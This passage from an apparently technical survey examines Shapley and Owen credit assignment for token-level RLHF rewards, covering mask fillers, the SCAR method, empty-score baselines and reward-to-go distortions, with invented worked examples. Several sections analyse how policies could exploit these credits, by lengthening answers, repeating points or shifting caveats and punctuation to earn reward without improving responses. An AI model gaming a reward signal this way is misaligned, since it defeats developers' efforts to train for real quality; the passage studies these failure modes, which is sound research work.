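$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^{|S|}\,t^{\,n-|S|-1}\,dt = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

That is the weight the Shapley formula gives to S, so the model is trained on the sets in the same proportions as the formula uses them.

An ordinary next-token model is trained to predict each token from the intact text before it, so no token comes to mean that a word is missing. Madsen and colleagues conclude that zero embeddings and padding are out-of-distribution for such models, meaning unlike the inputs they were trained on. Frye and colleagues raised the same objection to independent replacement. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, similarly distinguishes models trained to fill masks, which it describes as well suited to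 attribution, from models that generate text from left to right.

Madsen and colleagues compute credits with Integrated Gradients, along the line from the mask token's vector to the word's vector. The model was trained on the two ends of this line, but the vectors in between generally belong to no token, so it is an overstatement to describe the line, as Madsen and colleagues do, as a path of states the model was trained on.

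Qin and colleagues, by contrast, favor masking. They masked words in prompts to 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families. They reject zeros and averages because these can be out-of-distribution, but say a mask token removes a word's meaning without this problem and gives "a clean and consistent baseline". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same claim in almost the same words.

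Qin and colleagues tested next-token models and used an existing token as the "mask". According to their appendix, they used the token for unknown text where a model had a suitable one, and otherwise the padding token. In most of the Qwen models and in OLMo 2, the padding token also marks the end of a text. In one Llama variant, it marks the end of a conversational turn. These markers have strong learned meanings, and neither means "a word is missing here". If the end-of-text marker replaces "not" in "The train does not stop here", the model receives "The train does", then the end of a document, then "stop here".

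Their theorems don't settle the matter either. One shows that the effects of groups of words add up to the model's output on every masked input, but this holds for any filler because it only rearranges the outputs. Another shows that only a few groups matter, but it assumes that the model performs well on masked inputs, which is the point in dispute. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares next-token and mask-trained models, and avoids the difficulty by giving the next-token models altered wording instead of mask tokens.

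Madsen and colleagues' argument is stronger for reward models. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a scoring layer to a next-token model, which hasn't learned to represent a missing word. Starting from a mask-trained model would only partly help. It may represent a gap correctly, but it normally would not have been trained to score responses with gaps.

Developers could include masked responses in the reward model's training, but they would have to decide what scores to give them. If each masked response keeps the full response's score as its target and training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average score of all responses that share the visible words. This is conditional replacement. It would give the mask token a clear meaning, but choosing it would also mean taking a side in the dispute over correlated features.

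### Sampling a replacement

One can also get conditional replacement by sampling words for the gap. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages a classifier's output f over possible replacements, weighted by how likely each is in context:

$$v(N\setminus\{i\}) = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{other words})\, f(\text{text with } w \text{ at position } i).$$

The experiments used a classifier of positive and negative sentiment. Removing tokens in order of their credit reduced the classifier's confidence faster with this method than with zeros or the unknown-word token. The zero filler often failed completely to explain a prediction. The researchers left out the mask token because, they said, it exists only for pre-training.

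Sampling gives the reward model plausible text, but predictable words lose credit. Suppose a response scores 2 with the right word and 1 with any other. If the sampling model restores the right word 90% of the time, the average score after resampling is 1.9, and the word gets a credit of only 0.1. If the sampling model restores it 10% of the time, the credit is 0.9, even though the right word still adds 1 to the score. Training on these credits therefore rewards surprising words more, and how surprising a word is depends on the sampling model. The same applies when a method resamples whole steps or actions.

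### Comparing fillers on the same model

Two papers that tested different fillers with next-token models report that the choice had little effect on their conclusions. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compares blocked attention with random replacement tokens. With random tokens, the measured quality of the explanations hardly differed for Mistral 7B and was slightly lower for GPT-2. The relative performance of the attribution methods stayed the same for both models.

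*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) replaces zero embeddings with padding tokens in tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. One of the paper's own methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on Llama and Qwen its ranking against the comparison methods did not change. The paper avoids using beginning-of-text or end-of-text markers as fillers because models can give them a lot of attention whatever they contain. But Qwen's padding token is its end-of-text marker, so the precaution doesn't work for Qwen.

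These results are useful for choosing an attribution method but less reassuring for someone who wants to use the credits as rewards. Both experiments used fillers to evaluate explanations and tested whether the same methods still ranked highest. A reward depends on the size and sign of each credit, and these can change a great deal while the ranking of methods stays the same.

### Credit for commas and full stops

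Some attribution methods favour certain words or positions even when these don't predict the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this with BERT, a mask-trained model from 2018, and its 2024 successor ModernBERT. They randomly ordered the tokens in 20-token sequences and gave each sequence a random label. One dataset used "table", "the" and full stops, another only full stops and commas, and a third a range of punctuation marks. As expected, the trained classifiers did no better than chance.

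For each of 1,000 test sequences, the researchers recorded which token got the most credit from each of six attribution methods, and they repeated this with ten training runs per model. Without any preference for particular positions or token types, the top credit would be spread evenly across them. The researchers measured how far the results were from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the averages over the six methods.

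| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Attributions for ModernBERT tended to depend less on a token's position and more on the token itself than those for BERT. When ModernBERT was given sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient put most of the top credit at the start of the text, with a position distance of 0.66. Integrated Gradients spread the credit more evenly over positions (0.16) but gave more of it to full stops than to commas. A version of SHAP had a position distance of 0.26 and a token distance of 0.05.

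Baseline choice can't explain all of these position preferences, because the plain gradient uses no baseline and had the strongest preference in most cases. Kamp and colleagues attribute the preferences to the combination of method, model and training run. They did not vary the filler, so the study can't show how much of SHAP's preference came from it.

They also trained both models to recognise causal statements, which the models did almost perfectly (F1 above 0.98). LIME, a method that tests altered copies of the input, mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence" for BERT. Integrated Gradients highlighted some causal verbs for ModernBERT, but also punctuation, determiners and words about the topic. The methods gave more credit to function words and punctuation when the text contained no causal statement. Something similar could happen with a response that has no particularly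 good or bad part, because efficiency still requires any difference between its full score and the empty score to be assigned to some of the tokens.

A common remedy is to leave punctuation out. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise, and Achara and colleagues exclude tokens that are only punctuation when they rank words. In a reward, this exclusion also affects what the credits add up to. If a trainer computes all the credits and then discards those for punctuation, the rest no longer add up to the full difference. If the punctuation always stays in place, the baseline becomes a response with only punctuation, and the credits add up to the difference between that baseline and the full response.

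### How reward models score incomplete text

Most tests of reward models on incomplete text use responses that stop early. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the reward for the first 100 tokens of a response correlated at 0.81 with the reward for the whole response. Some responses had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which probably raised the correlation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, in a test on 50 prompts, the correlation rose steadily as more of the response was scored. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) reports that the scores of good and bad responses differ less when only a short opening is scored, and trains a reward model on partial responses to make its scores more consistent.

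*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that cutting reward models' training responses to 50% or 40% of their length had minimal effect on the models' performance. Cutting them to 33% or 25% reduced performance slightly. This shows that the start of a response contains much of what people's preferences depend on, but not that a reward model trained on full responses can score partial ones.

A response that stops early is also the easiest case, because its opening is still normal text. The Shapley formula mostly needs scores for text with gaps in it. Xu and colleagues tested inputs closer to this on reward models for mathematics, which estimate the chance that a solution is correct. They removed the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed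 them most.

The damage was smaller when the reward model only had to choose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 66.5% with the full text, 66.1% without the question and 65.5% without the first half of the steps, compared with 64.4% for a single solution with no selection. Removing the first half of the steps also made the ranking of solutions much less like the original, so accuracy in picking a winner is a poor guide to whether the individual scores are stable.

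Xu and colleagues also found that replacing the question with a different one changed the scores more than deleting it. Randomizing the question's numbers had an especially large effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They conclude that these reward models reward consistency more than correct reasoning. A filler that contradicts the remaining text can therefore lower the score more than a deletion would, which gives the replaced unit extra credit.

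Correlations between partial and full scores can miss a related error. Suppose u(S) is the score that the units in S would get on their merits, and the reward model also subtracts p for every gap because the text looks damaged:

$$v(S) = u(S) - p\,(n-|S|).$$

If every test response has the same number of gaps, the penalty is the same for all of them and the correlation doesn't change. But the credits do, because adding a unit closes one gap, which raises every marginal contribution, and therefore every Shapley value, by p. With p = 0.1, fifty units that contribute nothing to the answer would receive a total credit of 5 for filling their places. The score of the complete response doesn't include this bonus, but a policy trained on these credits could increase its reward by writing more units.

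## SCAR and Shapley values paid as token rewards

A bonus for filling gaps affects training only if someone uses the credits as rewards. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) blanks out parts of a finished response, scores what is left with the reward model, turns the scores into Shapley credits and uses the credits as rewards in PPO. The rewards the policy trains on therefore depend on how *SCAR* handles the blanks, what score it assigns to an empty response and how it groups words.

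### From a finished response to token rewards

SCAR first splits the response into units. In very short responses, each token is a unit. For medium-length ones, Cao and colleagues run a constituency parser, which divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases, and use the phrases as units. In long responses, each sentence is a unit. Larger units require less computation but make the rewards coarser. If a response is one sentence long and sentences are the units, the whole score goes to the last token, as in ordinary RLHF.

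The reward model then scores the response with different sets S of units present. The units in S keep their places, and empty spaces fill the other positions. The complete response gets its usual score, R(x, y). Cao and colleagues define v(∅) = 0 for the response with no units.

A 53-token summary has 2⁵³ sets of tokens, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. To avoid scoring them all, Cao and colleagues compute Owen values, a variant of Shapley values. They arrange the tokens in a tree and score only the sets consistent with its groups. The number of scores then grows with the square of the number of tokens, which is about 2,800 for this summary.

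Each credit becomes a reward at the last token of its unit. Write k_t for the penalty for drifting from the starting model and c_t for the credit of the unit that ends at token t (zero if none does). The reward is

$$r_t = k_t + \alpha\, c_t + \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{if } t < T.\end{cases}$$

The parameter α sets how the credits are mixed with the ordinary reward given at the end. At α = 0 the policy gets only the final reward, and at α = 1 it gets only the credits. For "I like apples", with a score of 2.1 and credits of 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, α = 0.8 gives rewards of about 0.25, 0.49 and 1.35. The last reward is the sum of 0.93 from the credit for "apples" and 0.42 from the final reward.

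One of the paper's examples is a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and ends with praise for a "powerful and moving story". "Moving" gets a credit of 4.0 and "powerful" gets 2.2, while the complaint gets negative credit. The final full stop gets 0.8, slightly more than "story".

### Results on three tasks

Cao and colleagues trained three policies. GPT-2 small continued film reviews from IMDB, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive continuations. Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Its reward model was trained on 92,000 human comparisons and matched human preferences on about 74% of new pairs. OpenLLaMA-7B answered requests from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, and its 3-billion-parameter reward model was trained on the same data.

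The SCAR paper compares its method with the usual single reward, an even split of the reward over all tokens, and a split according to the reward model's attention. The table shows the average test reward over five training runs.

| Task | α in SCAR | Single final reward | Even split | Attention-based split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.8 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| TL;DR | 1.0 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
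| HH | 0.8 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

SCAR had the highest average on every task. Its lead over the attention-based split on IMDB is uncertain because that split's results had a spread of 1.60 across runs. On HH, the other two ways of splitting the reward did worse than not splitting it, so denser rewards don't always help.

These scores come from the same reward models that the policies trained on and could have learned to exploit, so Cao and colleagues also used other language models to compare responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SCAR's summaries in 61.2% of comparisons with the single-reward policy and 60.3% of those with the attention-based one. On HH, GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's responses in 56.3% and 54.9% of comparisons with the same two policies, respectively. These advantages are real but much more moderate than the jump from 1.60 to 4.35.

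On IMDB, SCAR also reached higher rewards than the single-reward policy at the same distance from the starting model. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains did not come from gibberish. The result is weaker evidence against subtler ways of exploiting the reward, such as a small change in length or punctuation, because these can happen without moving the policy far.

In the TL;DR comparison, all four methods are meant to give the same total reward for the same summary, and they differ only in when they give it. Yet the average test reward ranged from 1.60 to 4.35, so how a trainer divides a fixed total can make a large difference to the trained policy. Using a different filler as the baseline would also change how the total is divided, but the comparison doesn't show how much that would affect training.

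Cao and colleagues did not compare fillers. Shuyuan Zhang, a joint first author of *SCAR*, described the method again in December 2025 with the same blanks, definition of the empty score and results, and did not compare fillers there either. Cao and colleagues name the public PPO code they built on but don't link to code for SCAR itself, so readers can't check how they implemented the blanks.

### Why the best policy stays the same

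Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR does not change which policy is best. The proof adds up the rewards for a response y:

$$\sum_t r_t = \sum_t k_t + \alpha \sum_i \phi_i + (1-\alpha)R(x,y).$$

By efficiency, the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅). Since v(N) = R(x, y) and v(∅) = 0, the right-hand side becomes

$$\sum_t k_t + \alpha R(x,y) + (1-\alpha)R(x,y) = \sum_t k_t + R(x,y),$$

which is the total under ordinary RLHF. This is return equivalence: each complete response earns the same total under both schemes. Every policy therefore has the same expected total under both, and whichever policy is best under one is best under the other.

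The argument needs three conditions:

- The credits sum to R(x, y), which requires an empty score of 0 or a separate payment that makes up the difference.
- The trainer does not discount later rewards. With a discount, moving part of a reward to an earlier token would make it worth more.
- The policy receives every credit in full, without clipping or rescaling.

Cao and colleagues present the result as a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. A designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over all the steps, these additions sum to Φ(final state) − Φ(initial state) because the intermediate potentials cancel. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, so the potential may depend on what the policy has already written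 but not on what it will write next.

SCAR's credits don't have this form, because the credit for an early word depends on later ones. In the example from Koo and colleagues, "I" gets a credit of 0.32 when the full sentence is "I like apples". If the policy instead stops after "I like", and the reward model scores "I", "like" and "I like" at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the credit for "I" is ½[(0.3 − 0) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.35. The state after writing "I" is the same in both cases, so no single potential for that state can produce both credits.

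Koo and colleagues' proof has the same gap. They define the potential after a token as the sum of the credits up to that token, but those credits depend on the complete response. The potential therefore depends on more than the state, and their formula satisfies the algebra of potential-based shaping only for one finished response at a time.

SCAR's theorem still holds because equal totals are enough to keep the best policy the same. However, SCAR's credits may change the expected update at each token, which a true potential, such as the critic's estimate, would leave unchanged.

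### The score of a page of blanks

The proof sets v(∅) to 0. Suppose an implementation measures it instead, by giving the reward model a response of n blanks. Call the result b_n. The credits then sum to R(x, y) − b_n, and apart from the drift penalty the total reward is

$$\alpha\,[R(x,y) - b_n] + (1-\alpha)R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \alpha\, b_n.$$

b_n depends on n, the length of the response, which the policy affects, so it can change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. If b_n depended only on the prompt, all those responses would gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking would stay the same.

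Suppose, for illustration, that each blank position scores −0.02. With α = 1, a response with 50 extra tokens has an empty score one point lower, so it earns one point more in total credit even if the extra tokens don't improve it. The next table gives the calculation for two answers to the same question.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 60 | 110 |
| Reward model's score | 3.0 | 2.5 |
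| Score of the same number of blanks | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Total credit if v(∅) is measured | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Total credit if v(∅) is set to 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Total if v(∅) is measured and then added back | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The reward model scores the short answer half a point higher, but the measured credits total half a point more for the long one. If blanks scored +0.02 per position instead, the credits would reward writing less. Either way, the best policy would change. Adding b_n back as a separate reward, for example at the last token, restores the original total.

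Setting v(∅) to 0 also prevents the problem in the total. If every gap lowers the score by the same amount p, and the all-blank response would score 0 without these penalties, this change also subtracts p from each Shapley credit, which cancels the bonus for filling gaps. When the penalties are less regular, only the total is protected, because the reward model still scores the partly blank versions and those scores affect how the total is divided.

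The length limits in SCAR's experiments would have kept such an effect small on some tasks. The table again assumes −0.02 per blank position and an empty score that is measured but not added back.

| Task | Permitted length in tokens | Largest difference | Largest extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 16–24 | 8 | 0.13 |
| TL;DR | Up to 53 | 52 | 1.04 |
| HH | 8–256 | 248 | 3.97 |

On IMDB, the extra reward is tiny next to SCAR's lead of 2.41 over the single final reward. On TL;DR, it could reach about a point if summaries may stop early, though Cao and colleagues also apply a penalty of −1 to summaries that run over the limit. There is much more room on HH, where 24 extra tokens would add 0.38, as much as SCAR's whole lead over the single final reward. This does not mean that length explains the lead, since the test scores come straight from the reward model and don't include the credits.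 But the extra reward would reward the policy for lengthening its answers, and the paper doesn't report average response length, which would help to rule out such lengthening.

Whether SCAR's own runs had such a term depends on an implementation detail. Cao and colleagues computed the credits with a public Python package named after SHAP. The package's documentation for SHAP's tree-based explainer lists the credits and an "expected value" as separate outputs. For text with a single filler, the expected value is the score of the fully masked text, so the credits alone sum to the difference between the full text's score and that score. To match the paper's formula, a programmer would have to override the masked text's score or add it back, and the paper doesn't describe either step.

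By default, SHAP's text masker replaces masked tokens with the tokenizer's mask token, or with an ellipsis if there isn't one, so SCAR's blanks would have required a different setting. The masker can also replace a run of masked tokens with a single mask. With that option, a fully masked response looks the same whether it had 20 tokens or 200, and the length term in the total disappears. A software default could therefore determine whether the policy gets more reward for longer responses. The option would also change how credit is divided, because scattered gaps still count separately.

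### Filling the gaps with the policy's own words

Cao and colleagues describe the blanks as a practical approximation. Ideally, they write, v(S) could be the expected reward when the units in S stay fixed and the current policy writes the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\bigl[R(x,y') \mid y'_S = y_S\bigr].$$

This is conditional replacement, with the policy supplying the stand-ins. The reward model would receive complete responses without blanks, which would answer an objection in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that SCAR needs a reward model that can score partial responses, and that standard preference models can't do this. It does not test SCAR's blanks, however, and in one of its own tasks it scores selected sentences with a preference-trained reward model. Leaving out whole sentences usually does less damage than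 leaving out words, but the reward model still receives an incomplete text.

SCAR divides the score of a full response, but it calculates the division from the reward model's scores for texts with parts removed. These texts may be further from the reward model's training data than unfinished responses are. Cao and colleagues list the ability to score partial text as an assumption of their method. Zhang's later account treats the problem of scoring unfinished responses as solved, because SCAR divides the score of a full one instead.

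Sampling from the policy would also give the empty score a clear meaning. With no units fixed, v(∅) is the policy's average score on the prompt, and the credits sum to the response's score minus that average. GRPO uses an estimate of the same difference, since it subtracts the average score of a group of responses. If the policy can choose the length of the stand-ins, the average depends only on the prompt and the length term vanishes. If it has to fill exactly n positions, the average also depends on n, and the length term remains. Setting v(∅) to 0 would not fit this version, because it would add the average score back to the credits and spread it over the units regardless of what they contributed.

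Credits would also change as the policy learns if the filler were sampled from the policy itself. Predictable words lose credit under any sampled filler, and here the policy determines which words are predictable. If the policy writes a phrase worth 2 points with probability q, the phrase gets a credit of 2(1 − q), which shrinks as the policy learns to use it because the baseline score rises. If a blank in its place scores 0, that baseline is fixed and the credit under SCAR's approximation stays at 2.

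Sampling replacements from the policy is difficult because a language model writes from left to right. It can easily continue an opening, but it can't directly sample a missing middle that has to fit a fixed ending. A trainer could use a separate model to fill such gaps, but then the replacements would no longer come from the policy. The trainer could instead sample whole responses and keep those that contain the fixed words, but this would discard nearly all of them. Estimating an average would also take several samples for each set of fixed words, whereas leaving the gaps blank requires only one score per set.

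### The parse tree as a second choice

The blanks determine what each partial text looks like. The tree determines which partial texts count. Where a Shapley value averages over every order of adding the units, an Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. Suppose there are m groups, and unit i belongs to a group B with b members. Let Q be a selection of q other groups, included in full, and T a selection of other members of B. Then

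$$\phi_i^{\text{Owen}} = \sum_{Q}\;\sum_{T \subseteq B\setminus\{i\}} \frac{q!\,(m-q-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(b-|T|-1)!}{b!}\,\bigl[v(Q\cup T\cup\{i\}) - v(Q\cup T)\bigr].$$

The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order inside group B. A tree repeats this weighting for groups within groups. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* gives "Winter values" as another name for this nested version.

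Koo and colleagues also use Owen values and write that these "provably produce the same solution" as Shapley values. This is false in their three-word example. If "like" and "apples" form a group, Owen values exclude the two orders that put "I" between them. The average for "I" is then 0.35 over the remaining four orders, compared with 0.32 over all six.

| Grouping | I | like | apples |
|---|---|---|---|
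| "like" with "apples" | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| "I" with "like" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| "I" with "apples" | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| Average of the three | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| Shapley value | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1.17 |

*On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values* (López and Saboya, 2009), which Koo and colleagues cite, instead proves that the Shapley value is an average of Owen values over all groupings with the same number of groups of the same sizes. This is why the last two rows of the table agree. A single tree gives only one of the values in that average. According to the SHAP documentation, Owen and Shapley values do coincide for linear models, in which each unit adds the same amount whatever else is present. A reward model that reads words in context is not linear in this way.

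The differences introduced by the tree are at most 0.03 in the three-word example, but they can be much larger when units duplicate each other. Suppose a response makes a claim and names two sources, and the reward model gives it 1 point if the claim appears with at least one source and 0 otherwise.

| Grouping | Claim | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
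| Claim with source A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Source A with source B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the claim and source A form a group, source B never changes the score. If it comes before the group, the claim is still missing, and if it comes after, the claim and source A have already earned the point. When the two sources form a group, they share half of the point. A policy can switch between these cases through punctuation, by putting source A in the same sentence as the claim or by listing both sources in a separate sentence. The total remains 1 in each case, so the tree doesn't affect which response is best, but it does affect which words get the reward and when. The results on TL;DR show that such a division can matter a great deal.

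The tree also affects how the empty score changes each token's credit. In a tree that splits in two at each step, a unit that stands alone after d splits comes first in one out of every 2ᵈ permitted orders, so its credit contains −v(∅)/2ᵈ. Suppose a 50-token response would score −1 with every token blanked out, but the trainer sets v(∅) to 0. Under Shapley values, this lowers each token's credit by 0.02. Under a tree whose top split separates the final full stop from the rest of the response, the full stop's credit can fall by 0.5, while the other 49 tokens share the other 0.5 of the reduction.

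The printed formula for Owen values in Zhang's account leaves out the sum over members of the unit's own group, so it gives each unit its whole group's credit. With "like" and "apples" grouped, each would get 1.75 and "I" would get 0.35, for a total of 3.85 on a response that scores 2.1. The text around the formula describes the calculation correctly, so the error is probably in the write-up and not in the experiments. But code that followed the printed formula would not preserve the equal totals the proof depends on, and it would reward the policy more for units in large groups.

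The evidence on how much the grouping matters in training is mixed. On TL;DR, Cao and colleagues got similar reward curves whether they used tokens or phrases as units. A thousand training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases. Because the token version needed so much compute, they ran each version only once, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

Nath and colleagues found much larger effects. They trained language models to rewrite shopping queries, rewarding them for how well a search engine then ranked the relevant products (measured by NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1). They computed credits by joining neighbouring phrases of the query, up to a maximum width, and scoring the result. The trained policy scored 0.782 with a moderate maximum, 0.595 with a very wide one, and 0.113 when they allowed sets of phrases with gaps between them.

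This is direct evidence that the choice of which partial texts to score can affect the policy. It isn't a clean test of Owen's tree, though, because Nath and colleagues average over neighbouring runs, which is not Owen's rule even though they use his name. Allowing gaps also changes the text that the search engine receives, because deleting a middle phrase joins words that don't belong together. The drop to 0.113 may therefore be due as much to the deletion filler as to the grouping.

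## A useful caveat and a repeated point under different baselines

Because SCAR's credits add up to the reward model's score, the best policy under SCAR is also the best policy under ordinary RLHF. That doesn't guarantee that training moves towards it. PPO evaluates each token by its reward-to-go, which leaves out the credits of earlier tokens. With Shapley credits, this omission can make a helpful addition look harmful or a useless one look helpful, depending on the baseline. Cao and colleagues did not measure this effect, so the examples below use invented scores, with α set to 1 and the drift penalty ignored unless otherwise stated.

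### What reward-to-go leaves out

Suppose the policy has written some text h and now chooses what comes next, a. Let P be the sum of the credits for the text in h, and G the reward-to-go from a onward. If the credits add up to the score R of the whole response, then G = R − P, and the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\,G] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\,R] - \mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\,P].$$

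The first term on the right is the update that raises the expected score. Training follows it exactly only if the last term is zero.

It is zero when P is fixed before the policy chooses a, as it is with ordinary rewards. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) and *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (Holzleitner, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) both derive reward-to-go from the assumption that a reward may depend on the past but not the future.

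Shapley credits break this assumption. The credit for an opening sentence depends on the rest of the response, so P changes with the choice of a. For two possible choices a and b, with bars for averages over the ways the policy might continue,

$$\bar G(a)-\bar G(b) = \bigl[\bar R(a)-\bar R(b)\bigr] - \bigl[\bar P(a)-\bar P(b)\bigr].$$

The training signal for a choice is therefore its real effect on the score minus its effect on the credits of the text already written. The baseline influences only those credits, because they come from the scores of texts with parts replaced.

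### A caveat worth 0.1 points

A policy has answered a question about a museum with the claim "Entry is free on Sundays". It can stop there or add the caveat "but special exhibitions still cost money". The reward model scores the claim alone at 1.0 and the claim with the caveat at 1.1, so the caveat raises the score by 0.1.

The Shapley formula also needs a score for the caveat without the claim. Suppose that blanks replace the claim, that blanks alone score 0, and that the caveat after a row of blanks scores −0.5 because it doesn't answer the question. The credits are then

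$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_{\text{caveat}} &= \tfrac12\bigl[(-0.5-0)+(1.1-1.0)\bigr] = -0.20,\\
\phi_{\text{claim}} &= \tfrac12\bigl[(1.0-0)+(1.1+0.5)\bigr] = 1.30.
\end{aligned}$$

The credits add up to 1.1, as they should. If the policy stops after the claim, the claim gets 1.0 and no more credit follows. When the policy decides whether to go on, the reward-to-go is therefore 0 for stopping and −0.20 for adding the caveat, so training favours stopping. The caveat also raises the claim's credit by 0.30, which would more than offset the loss, but the reward-to-go excludes that increase because the claim comes before the decision.

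The next table repeats the calculation with other scores for the text that lacks the claim. The real responses still score 1.0 and 1.1.

| What replaces the claim | Without the caveat | With the caveat | Claim's credit if the policy stops | Claim's credit if it adds the caveat | Caveat's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks, and a lone caveat scores badly | 0 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.30 | −0.20 |
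| Blanks, and a lone caveat scores well | 0 | +0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| A typical claim | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

In the second row, the reward model gives higher scores to cautious wording even when it qualifies nothing, and the caveat receives three times its real worth in reward. A caveat that lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.9 would still receive a reward of +0.20, so training would teach the policy to add it.

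In the third row, the claim's credit stays at 0.40 whether or not the caveat follows, and the caveat's credit equals the amount it adds to the score. Each response's credits add up to 0.6 less than its score, so the difference doesn't affect their ranking. A trainer who used this filler but set the empty score to 0, as SCAR does, would give the caveat 0.40.

Using a typical claim as the baseline doesn't always solve the problem. It works here because the caveat adds 0.1 to the score with either the typical claim or the actual one. If the caveat instead lowered the score of a typical claim by 0.3, because most claims don't need one, the caveat's credit would be ½(−0.3 + 0.1) = −0.10. Training would then discourage the caveat in an answer that needed it.

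The error doesn't shrink in longer responses either. The caveat comes before the claim in half of all orders, no matter how many unrelated sentences surround them, so the score without the claim still gets half the weight.

The caveat's position also matters. If the policy opens with "Special exhibitions cost money, but", the reward-to-go at that point includes credit for both the caveat and the claim. The total is 1.1, which is correctly 0.1 higher than the total for an answer without the caveat. Training on these credits could therefore discourage caveats at the end of an answer while encouraging the same caveats at the start.

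### The critic, the final reward and the drift penalty

The critic can't correct this error because its estimate depends only on the text before the choice. If the policy adds the caveat half the time, an accurate critic predicts the average of the distorted rewards-to-go, which is −0.10 in the first row of the table. Subtracting that average gives an advantage of +0.10 for stopping and −0.10 for the caveat, so the gap is still 0.20 in the wrong direction.

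Mixing in the ordinary final reward helps, but only if it gets enough weight. With blanks and a lone caveat at −0.5, the signal in favour of the caveat is

$$\alpha(-0.20) + (1-\alpha)(1.1-1.0) = 0.1 - 0.3\alpha.$$

This is positive only for α below one third. It is −0.14 at α = 0.8, the value Cao and colleagues used for film reviews and for answering requests.

The drift penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change the direction. If the starting model adds the caveat half the time and the whole caveat counts as a single choice, training settles where the change in the log odds of adding it equals the signal divided by the penalty strength β. The table combines the invented museum scores with the settings from two of SCAR's tasks.

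| Setting | Caveat rate that maximises score minus penalty | Rate at which training on the credits settles |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.0, β = 0.05 (summaries) | 88% | 2% |
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 (answering requests) | 62% | 33% |

A stronger penalty keeps both rates closer to 50%, so it reduces the damage and the benefit together.

### A point made more than once

Repetition produces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the reward is 1 if a response makes a certain point at least once and 0 otherwise, and a response makes it k times. If blanks replace the removed text, any non-empty set of mentions scores 1. The mentions are interchangeable, so Shapley's symmetry axiom gives them equal credit. The efficiency axiom makes the credits sum to 1, so each mention gets 1/k.

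After making the point once, the policy can stop, with a reward-to-go of 0, or repeat the point and receive ½. The score is 1 in both cases. The repetition's ½ comes from the first mention, whose credit falls from 1 to ½, but reward-to-go doesn't count that loss. A third mention receives ⅓ and a fourth ¼. The second mention's reward-to-go also rises with the number of later repetitions, reaching 0.9 in a response with ten mentions.

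Other rules assign credit differently for the same response. A unit's leave-one-out credit is the full score minus the score with only that unit removed. Its order-of-writing credit is the rise in the score when the unit is added to the text before it.

| Rule and filler | First mention | Second | Third | Total | Signal for adding the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, blanks | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 | ⅓ |
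| Leave-one-out, blanks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of writing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, filler that already makes the point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out doesn't encourage repetition, because removing one mention of a point leaves the others in place. But for the same reason, the first mention gets no credit once a second exists. A policy that always repeats itself therefore earns no more for making the point than for leaving it out.

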